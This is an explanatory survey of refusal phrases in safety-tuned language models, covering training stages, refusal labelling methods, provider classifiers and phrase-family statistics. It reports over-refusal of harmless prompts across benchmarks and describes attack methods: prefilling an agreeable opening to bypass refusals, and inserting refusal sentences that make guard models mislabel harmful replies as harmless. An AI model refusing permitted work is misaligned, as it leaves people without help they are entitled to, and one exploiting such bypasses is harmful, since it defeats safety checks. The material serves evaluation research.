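# Refusal phrases in safety-tuned language models: why a few openings dominate and what depends on them

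## How a chat model comes to begin a reply with a refusal

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's messages. Part of its training teaches it to decline some requests, such as those for help with a burglary or a weapon. These refusals are usually short and formulaic. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides them into a statement of non-compliance ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request, for instance that it is illegal or could hurt someone.

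A refusal stem is the first few words of a refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry, but". Stems that share a core wording, such as "I can't help" and "I cannot provide", form a phrase family. The most common wording differs between models. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) added "I am not allowed to" to an existing list of refusal phrases because models of the Qwen family used it so often. A single model may use very few stems. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Both models are now old, so these figures may not hold for newer ones.

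These uniform openings could be a harmless habit of style, or much of the model's safety could depend on them. Finding out requires answering three questions. How strongly do a few openings dominate a given model's refusals to a given set of requests? How would the rest of the reply change if the opening changed? Is the refusal determined inside the model before the first word appears, or only through that word?

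### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, usually by a random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

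P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

After the first token of a reply, the probability of each token depends on the ones before it, which the model cannot delete. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, so the first token of the answer depends on that chain of thought as well as on the request.

Suppose someone asks a chat model how to get into a neighbour's locked house. The numbers below are invented.

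| Reply so far | Probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | "I" 0.92, "Sorry" 0.04, "To" 0.01, all others 0.03 |
| I | "cannot" 0.75, "'m" 0.20, all others 0.05 |
| I cannot | "help" 0.45, "provide" 0.35, "assist" 0.15, all others 0.05 |
| To | "get" 0.50, "open" 0.30, all others 0.20 |

The reply begins "I cannot" with probability 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69. After those words, three verbs that continue the refusal have 95% of the probability, and a set of instructions can hardly follow grammatically. About one time in a hundred, though, the model draws "To" first for the same request, and the most likely continuations are then the opening words of an answer.

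Real models show a similar split at the first token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared how refusals and other replies began when models gave free-form answers to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. With Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which most often started with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). The pattern also held for Qwen3-8B when "I" and "As" (from "As a language model") were counted together. The first token is therefore a good predictor of refusal, but this correlation doesn't show whether the token causes the refusal.

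The model conditions on whatever text stands at the start of the reply, whether or not it produced that text. Anyone who controls the software can therefore fix the first words and make the model continue from them, which is called prefilling. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can always do this. Prefilling a refusal stem is one way to test how the stem affects the rest of the reply. Attackers also use prefilling, starting the reply with an agreeable opening to try to avoid a refusal.

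The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer while the attack is in use. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmful, and called the share a harmfulness rate when there was no attack. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, scored models with several automated judges and warned that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

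### Layers and activations

A chat model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, to produce probabilities for the next token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how these layers work. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds two things to that vector: information that a component called attention gathers from this token and the ones before it, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called the activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

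Chat software also wraps each message in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These markers come after the whole request and before the first token of the reply, so their activations are a natural place to look for signs of a coming refusal. Arditi and colleagues used these activations to compute their refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activation on harmful requests and its mean activation on harmless ones.

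### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict each next token in a vast collection of documents; for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used 25 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text. It does not consistently answer or decline questions, and may follow a question with more questions. But its training documents include many refusals. Qi and colleagues point out that a text that opens with a refusal naturally continues without fulfilling the request, and that a model should learn this pattern in pretraining. On that view, a base model can already finish a refusal and mainly lacks the tendency to start one. Later training could then change little beyond the first few tokens of its replies, which Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment.

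Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the next stage. Developers collect requests together with model replies, written by people or by other language models, and training raises the probability of each token of the reply given the tokens before it. For safety, the collection pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with ordinary answers. The researchers behind *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

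loss = α × (loss on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the example reply. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful. For example, the model may over-refuse, which means refusing harmless requests, often ones that only sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a frozen program. The benchmark XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in form or vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts.

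After SFT, the model learns from comparisons or scores instead of example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine-tuned model produces several replies to a prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. Training then makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and trains directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply. It widens the gap in probability between the two, relative to the probabilities the model gave them before this stage. Many developers add reinforcement learning with rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether the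 answer to a maths problem is right.

### Which stages teach the refusals

Outsiders can only guess how most models learn to begin a reply with a refusal, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and a saved copy of the model for every stage of Olmo 3's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the prompts used to train the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million SFT prompts were safety prompts (roughly 5%), as were about 27,000 of the 260,000 DPO prompts (roughly 10%). The final reinforcement learning stage used general chat, maths and code.

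Latif and colleagues gave each saved copy the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and had another language model label the answers. The first column of figures below shows their unsafe rates. The other two columns come from Ettinger and colleagues, who used WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests to get them past a model's training, along with similarly worded harmless prompts.

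| Olmo 3 7B Instruct after | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts | Answers to harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 39.0% | – | – |
| SFT | 3.0% | 80.9% | 88.1% |
| DPO | above 3.9% | 72.5% | 96.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 69.1% | 98.0% |

Nearly all of the drop in unsafe answers happens during SFT. This included two rounds, because the developers started the Instruct version from the fine-tuned copy of their reasoning model, which had already seen safety examples. After the later stages, the model refused fewer of the disguised harmful prompts but also far fewer harmless ones, so over-refusal on this set dropped from about 12% to 2%. The design of the preference data may be part of the reason. For many pairs, Ettinger and colleagues used a large model's reply as the chosen one and a much smaller model's as the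 rejected one, and the difference in quality between them need not correspond to whether a reply refuses or complies.

Preference data that targets refusals can have a sharper effect. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse in Hausa. After SFT on their smaller, best-checked data set, it wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO reduced that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The researchers conclude that the model learned how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. But the quality of the refusals fell in the second step, and raters' scores after DPO put 94–95% of them in the low-quality band.

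DPO does not always teach a model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use it on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training measure separated chosen from rejected replies perfectly, but the text the model generated on its own did not change at all. This can happen because DPO compares the probabilities of two finished replies. A refusal can become much more likely relative to the rejected reply and still be too unlikely at the first token for the model to begin it. The developers turned to SFT on safety examples instead.

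The common account, in which SFT installs refusals and preference training adjusts their range, fits these cases fairly well, but pretraining data can evidently also affect how well refusals survive later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two copies of a partly trained model. One copy was trained on a final 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and the other on the same amount of safety-related text. Both then went through the same SFT and the same DPO on general preference data. DPO removed some refusals from both copies, but fewer from the one trained on safety text, even though that copy had not consistently refused more after SFT.

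Not all developers still teach plain refusal. OpenAI trained its o3 model that way, but for GPT-5 Thinking it switched to what it calls safe-completion training, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes as centred on the safety of the output. A model trained this way may answer part of a risky request and leave out the dangerous part without ever saying "I cannot". Counting refusal phrases would then miss much of what keeps the model safe.

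## Collecting replies and deciding which are refusals

How similar a model's refusals look depends on which replies count as refusals. Careless labeling can produce much of that similarity by itself, so researchers need to check the labels before sorting refusals by their openings.

### Prompts and settings

A prompt set for studying refusals needs harmful prompts, harmless ones, and borderline ones that only sound harmful or that reasonable people would judge differently. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used all three kinds. The study tests a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less, but it first screened 7,664 single prompts from ten public benchmarks. The benchmarks class 5,914 of these as harmless, 1,149 as controversial and 601 as harmful. Each of six models received every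 prompt once, in a fresh conversation.

The mix of prompts largely determines the overall refusal rate. Across the six models, refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on the safe prompts of XSTest, from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject (a newer set of harmless prompts that still provokes many refusals), and from 59.7% to 98.4% on the three harmful sets, so rates are comparable only within a set. The easy harmless sets also produce too few refusals to study, since 0.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts is a single reply.

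Sampling settings control how the software draws each token. The best known, temperature, determines how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Jordan sent no sampling settings, so each model ran on its provider's defaults, as it does for ordinary users. This makes the results realistic but hard to repeat, because providers can change a model or its defaults without notice. Someone who runs an open-weight model can fix the temperature and the random seed to make the results easier to repeat.

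Setting the limit on reply length too low can also cause replies to be mislabelled. OpenAI's reasoning models use part of the limit for reasoning that the user never sees, and Jordan found that GPT-5 mini returned no visible text with a limit below 2,048 tokens. An empty reply is a failed call, but a program that checks only for harmful content would count it as safe. A short limit can also cut off an answer that follows an apology. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) labelled full replies to harmful prompts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, and counted 62.7% as refusals. In a later test with 100 harmful prompts, they gave a judge model at most the first 30 tokens of each reply, and it classified 74% as refusals. The prompts and the labelling also differed, so truncation may explain only some of the gap.

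With one reply per prompt, we also can't tell whether the model would refuse again. Jordan took the prompts outside the harmful sets that a model had refused and asked it each one four more times. The models then gave a mix of refusals and answers on between 1.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these prompts. These shares are rough, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could be anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how one treats replies on which the judges disagreed.

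### Three ways to label a reply

String matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. It takes very little compute, gives the same result every time, and uses a list that anyone can inspect. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) used a list of 208 phrases in a defence that keeps learning while it is in use. Whenever a reply contained one of the phrases, the system treated the request as harmful and trained itself to refuse it more firmly. A quick check is convenient there, but the system can't learn from refusals that contain none of the listed phrases.

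A judge model reads the request and the reply and assigns a label. Jordan used two judges for each model tested, both from companies other than the one that made it, and did not show them which model had written the reply or which set the prompt came from. The possible labels were "complied", "partial", "refused" and "clarify", with "clarify" used for replies that contained only a question for the user. A reply counted as a refusal if both judges labeled it "refused".

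Most of the difficulty lies in writing the judge's instructions. Jordan's rubric classifies a reply by the content it delivers, so an answer surrounded by warnings still counts as compliance. An offer to do a different task counts as a refusal, because someone who asks for a fake review and gets marketing tips has not received the review. Requests with a false premise need their own rule. If a person asks how much lemon juice cures cancer and learns that no amount does, the reply counts as compliance because it gave the information requested. If the person wanted an article promoting the cure and got the same correction, the reply counts as a refusal. Habibi and colleagues divided replies into four types of refusal and five types of compliance, and "correction" appears in both lists.

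Researchers check the other two methods against human reading, but it is slow, so they usually read only a sample. Jordan reports that an author labelled 100 replies without seeing the judges' labels. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and the human label matched theirs on 81 of those 89 (91.0%). With so few replies, the true figure could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply a refusal or a partial answer and the human labelled it compliance, so these judges probably overcount refusals slightly.

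Raw agreement can flatter a judge when nearly all replies belong to one class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Habibi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.934 between human and model labels on 100 replies. In one of Jordan's smaller tests, two judges agreed on 86.1% of 36 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but kappa was only 0.21 because they would have agreed on about 82% by chance.

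A human sample can also correct the judge's overall rate, provided that it includes random replies from both sides of the judge's decision:

corrected rate = (share labelled refusal × fraction of those that humans confirm) + (share labelled answer × fraction of those that humans call refusals)

Suppose a judge labels 20% of replies as refusals, and people confirm 90% of these but find that 2% of the rest are also refusals. The corrected rate is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 19.6%. Jordan's own check cannot be used for this correction because it deliberately favoured difficult replies.

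### How a phrase list makes refusals look alike

String matching can overstate how common stock phrases are in refusals, because it counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase on the list. Suppose a model writes 100 refusals, 60 with a listed phrase and 40 in other words, such as "That's one I'll leave alone." String matching finds only the first 60, so a researcher who then sorts them will find that every refusal contains a listed phrase, when the true share is 60%.

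This problem affects a share of the refusals that a list has found, but not a share of all replies, such as the 96.1% that Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Jordan's screening shows how large the errors from string matching can be with recent models. Matching against an established list of refusal openings classified 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the judges classified 20.9% as refusals. For Claude Opus 5, string matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

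| What counts as a refusal | GPT-5 mini | Claude Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply with a listed phrase | 32.8% | 7.0% | 4.7 |
| A reply that both judges call a refusal | 20.9% | 11.5% | 1.8 |
| The same, plus requests that the provider blocked | 20.9% | 20.7% | 1.0 |

The last row is calculated from Jordan's counts. GPT-5 mini refuses nearly five times as often as Opus 5 when refusals are identified by string matching, but less than twice as often when they are identified by the judges' labels.

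The list overcounts GPT-5 mini's refusals because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounts Opus 5's refusals because that model tends to open them conversationally, in words that the list does not contain. The published rates imply that at least 36% of the GPT-5 mini replies that the list flagged were not refusals by the judges' standard (11.9 of 32.8 points), and that the list missed at least 39% of Opus 5's refusals (4.5 of 11.5 points). The actual errors may be larger, since false alarms and misses partly cancel out in a total.

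This also shows how large the circularity is for Opus 5. By definition, every refusal that the list found contains a listed phrase, but at most 61% of the refusals that the judges found contain one. Adding phrases to the list would catch more of Opus 5's refusals, but the list would still miscount GPT-5 mini's answers that begin like refusals, and it could miscount more of them.

The judged rates are also inexact. Split decisions and partial answers count as non-refusals, so some of the apparent false alarms for GPT-5 mini are probably borderline cases. The two models also had different pairs of judges, because no judge could come from the same company as the model it judged. Neither issue comes close to explaining a gap of 12 points in one model and more than 4 points in the opposite direction in the other.

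### Refusals that the model did not write

Commercial providers often run separate classifiers alongside the chat model. An input classifier can stop a request before or during the model's reply, and an output filter can withhold a finished reply. The user gets no answer in any of these cases, but only a refusal that the model wrote can provide evidence about its refusal stems.

With Opus 5, the input classifier blocked 794 of Jordan's 7,664 prompts, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and GPT-5 mini had none. If blocks count as refusals, Opus 5 has 1,584, about half of them from the classifier, and GPT-5 mini has 1,599, so users would see practically the same refusal rate. The 11.5% in the table evidently excludes the blocked prompts, since 790 is 11.5% of the remaining 6,870 prompts and 10.3% of the full set.

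Omitting the classifier's blocks without saying so can make a model seem less cautious than the service around it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 59.7% of prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. The classifier blocked another 34.6%, bringing the total to 94.3%, nearly the same as the 94.2% that GPT-5 mini refused without any blocks. On OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal of harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% and Opus 5 refused a further 6.2%, so about three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier.

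Blocks could also distort a study of phrasing. If a provider returns a standard notice for each blocked request and the researcher's program saves it as a reply, hundreds of identical "refusals" enter the data. Jordan separated the layers using the information that providers send with each reply, such as the reason generation stopped and any policy error code. Running an open-weight model on one's own machine avoids this problem unless one adds a classifier.

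### Using the probability of "I can't"

Researchers can estimate how inclined a model is to refuse without generating a reply. Habibi and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a prompt and calculated the probability that its reply would begin with "I can't". The phrase is three tokens in this model, so the calculation multiplies three probabilities. They did this for both the straight and the curly apostrophe and added the results. The measure is quick, and because it is continuous, it is useful for detecting small changes inside a network or during training.

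They tested it against their labels for the replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The model had refused 3,516 of the prompts. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of these refusals, and the remaining roughly 420 used different wording.

They also test whether the probability predicts refusal, and report an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that the model refused has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that it answered, with ties counting as half. For example, if three refused prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and two answered prompts score 0.3 and 0.05, the refused prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score that contains no information gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

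The probability of "I can't" scores 0.764, which means it ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. That is good enough for comparing averages over many prompts but too weak for labelling individual ones. A phrase can cover most refusals and still rank prompts poorly, for example if it is also fairly probable on prompts the model answers.

The absolute values are harder to interpret. Habibi and colleagues say that the log-probability of "I can't" is low even for prompts that the model refuses, and their fitted cut-off for harmful prompts is about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. But in a later comparison they give the average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts as 0.63. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to use the measure to rank prompts than to treat it as the literal chance of refusal.

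Like a phrase list, it also misses refusals that are worded differently, since it covers a single stem in a single model. It would miss almost all refusals from Gemma-7b-1.1-IT, which nearly always opens with "I am unable". Training can also change how well the measure fits a model. Habibi and colleagues added "I can't provide this." to the start of the refusals in their training examples so that these would match the measure. After such training, a higher score partly reflects a preference for that wording, and only a judge or a human reader can tell how much the model's behaviour has changed.

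### Guard models and refusal wording

Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts and replies as harmful or harmless. Chat services use them as filters, and researchers use them as judges. Some learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, the same faulty rule that string matching applies by design. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) first examines the data used to train guards. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In a second set, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". Developers often get their safe examples from models that refuse and their harmful ones from models without safety training, so replies that combine a refusal phrase with harmful content are rare. A guard can therefore do well on such data by following the faulty rule.

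Feng and colleagues then tested nine guards by adding a refusal sentence to otherwise unchanged harmful replies. They counted how often a guard that had correctly labelled a reply harmful now labelled it harmless. For the guard trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusal sentences caused this switch in 37.7% of the harmful replies in one test set, compared with only 0.7% for three neutral sentences. Two guards trained on a set with more varied safe replies, including explanations and offers of other help, switched on about 5%, hardly more than with neutral sentences. This fits the idea that narrow training data causes the problem, though the guards differ in other ways too.

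The researchers built these mixed replies themselves, so the results do not show how often a guard makes this mistake with replies that a chat model wrote. But GPT-5 mini can open with a refusal phrase and then answer. If the request is harmful, a guard with this weakness may score such a reply as safe, which would make the measured attack success rate too low.

Guards are better at recognising refusals than at judging harm. Five of the nine also state whether a reply is a refusal. On ordinary replies, these five found 98% to nearly 100% of the refusals but recognised only 81% to 90% of the compliant replies as compliant. Like Jordan's judges, they call too many replies refusals. Their errors about harm and about refusal only partly coincide. When a refusal sentence made a guard call a harmful reply harmless, the guard often still recognised that the reply complied. A study that needs both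 labels should therefore collect them separately.

Scoring methods can disagree considerably. Kaneko and colleagues scored the same replies from an undefended GPT-4o mini under one attack in three ways. The attack success rate was 67% with the guard model Llama Guard, 59% with word lists, and 45% when they checked whether each reply was closer to a sample answer or to a sample refusal.

### A labelling protocol

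1. Choose harmful, harmless and borderline prompts, and report each set separately. Include enough prompts that the model actually refuses, because the later analysis uses only those.
2. Record the exact model version, date, system prompt, sampling settings and length limit. Run a few prompts first to check that replies are neither empty nor cut off.
3. Collect several complete replies per prompt. Save the full text along with the stop reason and any error code.
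4. Set aside failed calls, provider blocks and filtered replies before labelling. Report their numbers next to the refusal rate, and state which prompts the rate is a share of.
5. Write the rubric before looking at the openings. Give separate labels to refusals, partial answers, questions back to the user and answers that begin with a refusal phrase, and decide in advance how to treat corrected premises.
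6. Have two judge models from other developers label every reply, without telling them which model wrote it. Label harmfulness as a separate question.
7. Check the judges for reliance on refusal wording. Take replies that people have labelled as answers despite a refusal phrase, remove the phrase and see whether the judges change their labels.
8. Have at least two people read all replies on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Report kappa as well as raw agreement, and correct the overall rate if the errors lean one way.
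9. Run string matching last, on the labelled replies, and report its false alarms and misses for each model. Use the human and judge labels, never the phrase list, to select the refusals whose openings are to be compared.

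## Sorting refusals into phrase families and measuring how alike they are

Once researchers have labelled a model's refusals, they can sort them by wording and count each group. The counts depend heavily on how much of each refusal they compare. "I cannot help with that" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" have the same first token and the same meaning, but their first five words differ. A claim such as "90% of this model's refusals are alike" therefore means little without the grouping rule.

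### By the first token

The simplest rule compares only the first token. Researchers can average the probabilities of possible first tokens over many requests without generating full replies. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, did this with Llama-3 8B. The model tended to open refusals with "I", while the first tokens of its replies to harmless requests were more evenly spread.

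*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* measured which words opened free-form replies to WMDP questions. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of Qwen3-8B's refusals and 0.8% of its other replies. The researchers identified refusals by string matching, so the high shares are partly circular.

The first token also predicts refusal less well than these shares suggest, because refusals were rare. Llama-3.1-8B gave 3,713 refusals and 32,967 other replies. About 560 (1.7%) of those other replies also began with "I", so about 87% of all its replies that began with "I" were refusals. Qwen3-8B refused 375 times in more than 29,000 replies, and only about 60% of its replies that began with "I" or "As" were refusals.

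Grouping refusals by first token also merges different phrase families, because "I cannot", "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "I am unable" all begin with "I". The two models that Qi and colleagues tested look almost identical by first token, even though Llama-2-7B-Chat usually opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT with "I am unable".

This is partly specific to English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) lists the first tokens that distinguish refusals from replies to harmless prompts in several languages. In English, "I" is on the list for all three models tested. In Korean, Qwen2.5-7B and gemma-2-9B typically start with 죄, the first syllable of an apology, while Llama-3.1-8B starts with 저, a polite word for "I". Counting first tokens could therefore reveal a difference between models in Korean that would not show up in English.

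### By the first five words

In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) counted the most common five-word openings in three models' replies to 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's HH data set. They call these words tokens, but the openings they list are made up of whole words. A model's own tokens are often shorter (Llama-3.2-3B splits "I can't" into three), so five of them would cover less text.

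| Model | Three most common openings | Total for the ten most common | Minimum share of safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I can't accommodate that request." (249), and the same sentence with "fulfill" (246) or "support" (180) | 1,119 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | "It's important to note that" (192), the same with "clarify" (74), and "I'm an AI and I" (83) | 701 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "I'm sorry, but I cannot" (240), the same with "can't" (53), and "I'm really sorry, but I" (90) | 576 | 29% |

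The last column gives minimums because Chae and colleagues counted only safe replies and do not state how many each model gave. Each model gave at most 2,000, so dividing by 2,000 gives the lowest possible share. If Mistral gave only 1,400 safe replies, for example, its ten most common openings would cover 50% of them.

Some safe replies are also not refusals. "It's important to note that" can introduce a harmless answer, and "I'm really sorry to hear", which is on the lists for both Mistral and Qwen, probably expresses sympathy for someone in distress. The counts therefore describe how safe replies begin, including those that aren't refusals. They match refusals most closely for Llama, whose ten openings all start with "I can't".

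Grouping replies by their first five words separates apologies from expressions of sympathy, but it also separates openings that hardly differ. Llama's "I can't provide information on" and "I can't provide information or" count as two openings, with 46 replies each. The next table sorts each model's ten most common openings in three ways and gives the share of the largest group. The shares come from the published counts. Sorting openings into phrase families required some judgement, such as the decision to keep sympathy separate from apology.

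| Grouping rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five words | 22% | 42% | 27% |
| Phrase family | 100% | 77% | 45% |
| First token | 100% | 100% | 55% |

Of the three models, Llama has the most varied openings by the five-word rule but the most uniform by phrase family, because it uses one construction with many different verbs. Qwen repeats a single exact wording more often than Llama does.

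### By meaning

The opening words of a refusal may not contain the refusal itself, so *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) instructs the labeller to find the first clause in which the assistant explicitly declines and copy 4 to 12 words from there. In "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", the copied words start at "but I cannot". A remark that something is illegal or harmful does not count as declining unless the assistant also says that it will not or cannot help.

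Sorting refusals by the clause that declines the request puts "I'm sorry, but I cannot" in the same family as "I cannot". This suits a study of how models decline requests, but a study of how the first words affect the rest of the reply should sort by the opening, because a model that has written "I'm sorry" can still continue with something other than "cannot".

One can also sort refusals by the reason they give, whatever their wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, did this with categories from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context. They gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and a judge model labelled the 3,200 replies. About 77% were refusals in the model's own words. Of these, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or illegal, and 23% gave no reason, which the researchers call a bare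 refusal. Another 6% cited the model's rules, and 1% claimed the model couldn't do the task. These labels seem reliable, since two people who labelled 100 replies agreed on every reason, and the judge matched the human labels on 72 of the 77 refusals among them.

The categories are broad, however. A refusal that calls a request illegal in five words and one that discusses the possible victims for three paragraphs both fall in the ethical category. Sorting by reason also discards the openings, so it can't show whether refusals with different reasons all start with "I can't".

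Software can group replies by meaning without predefined categories. One method groups replies by their sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Another uses a model trained to recognise entailment and groups two replies together if each implies the other.

These methods can disagree widely. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) grouped repeated answers to the same question and counted how often they all fell into one group. In one comparison, this happened for 28.5% of questions when the researchers grouped answers by shared words, and for between 6.0% and 9.0% when they used entailment models, which tended to treat paraphrases as different answers. In another comparison, it happened for 40.0% of questions with shared words and 79.0% with embeddings. Entailment models therefore found more variety than grouping by shared words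 did, while embeddings found much less.

That study used general questions. With refusals, an entailment model might separate "I can't help with that" from "I'm unable to assist", and embeddings might merge a bare refusal with one that gives a reason. Anyone using either method should read a sample from each group before trusting the number of groups.

### Differences between models, and changes since 2024

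In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave 510 harmful prompts to nine models and counted each model's three most common refusal phrases. For Claude 3 Opus, these were "I apologize" (295 replies), "I'm sorry" (167) and "No" (13). Together they accounted for 93% of its replies. The model refused 482 of the prompts, so these phrases opened nearly 99% of its refusals if every reply with one of them was a refusal. The top three phrases covered between 60% and 87% of replies from the other eight models. Separately, the researchers claim that uniform refusals are linked to better security.

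GPT-4o had the lowest share, 60%, but its figures depend heavily on how the phrases are grouped. The researchers listed "I'm really sorry" (131 replies) and "I'm sorry" (127) as separate phrases. Together they opened 258 replies, the same number that GPT-4 began with "I'm sorry". As published, GPT-4's most common phrase opened 51% of its replies and GPT-4o's only 26%, but that gap disappears if the two GPT-4o phrases are counted as one.

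Two years later, Li, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often repeated the same refusal word for word. Of its 144 bare refusals, 72% (about 104) were "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Bare refusals made up 92% of all GPT-4o's refusals, so this sentence accounts for roughly two thirds of its refusals and about half of its replies to the 200 prompts. One variant differed only by adding the word "but".

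Llama-3.1-8B had a similar template. Most of its refusals were bare, and these usually read "I can't fulfill that request", sometimes with "accommodate" in place of "fulfill". Chae and colleagues used different prompts and found that the same two openings were the model's most common, which suggests that the template does not depend much on the prompt set.

In the main comparison, only GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama-3.1 mostly gave bare refusals, and all three were released before the other models. By contrast, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Apologies have become rare in the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li, Wang and colleagues compared over time. Models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those released by early 2026 in 0–4%. A phrase list built around "I'm sorry" would now miss nearly all refusals from these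 two companies' models. Apologies are still more common in some other developers' models, such as Qwen3-32B (61% of refusals) and the smaller Qwen3-8B (14%).

These styles are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the test in August 2026 with 13 of the models and a partly new set of 262 prompts, the rates of features such as apologies and offers of other help changed by about 3.4 percentage points on average.

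Li, Wang and colleagues describe the refusals of newer models as more varied in meaning, but they have weaker evidence for this than for their finding that newer models give more reasons. They report the share of identical refusals only for GPT-4o. A refusal that gives a reason will rarely match another word for word, because it usually mentions the request, but it could still begin with a stock phrase. When refusals are sorted by type of reason, Claude Opus 4.6 is as uniform as GPT-4o. Opus 4.6 gives ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, and GPT-4o gives no reason in 92% of its refusals.

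### Entropy and stable rank

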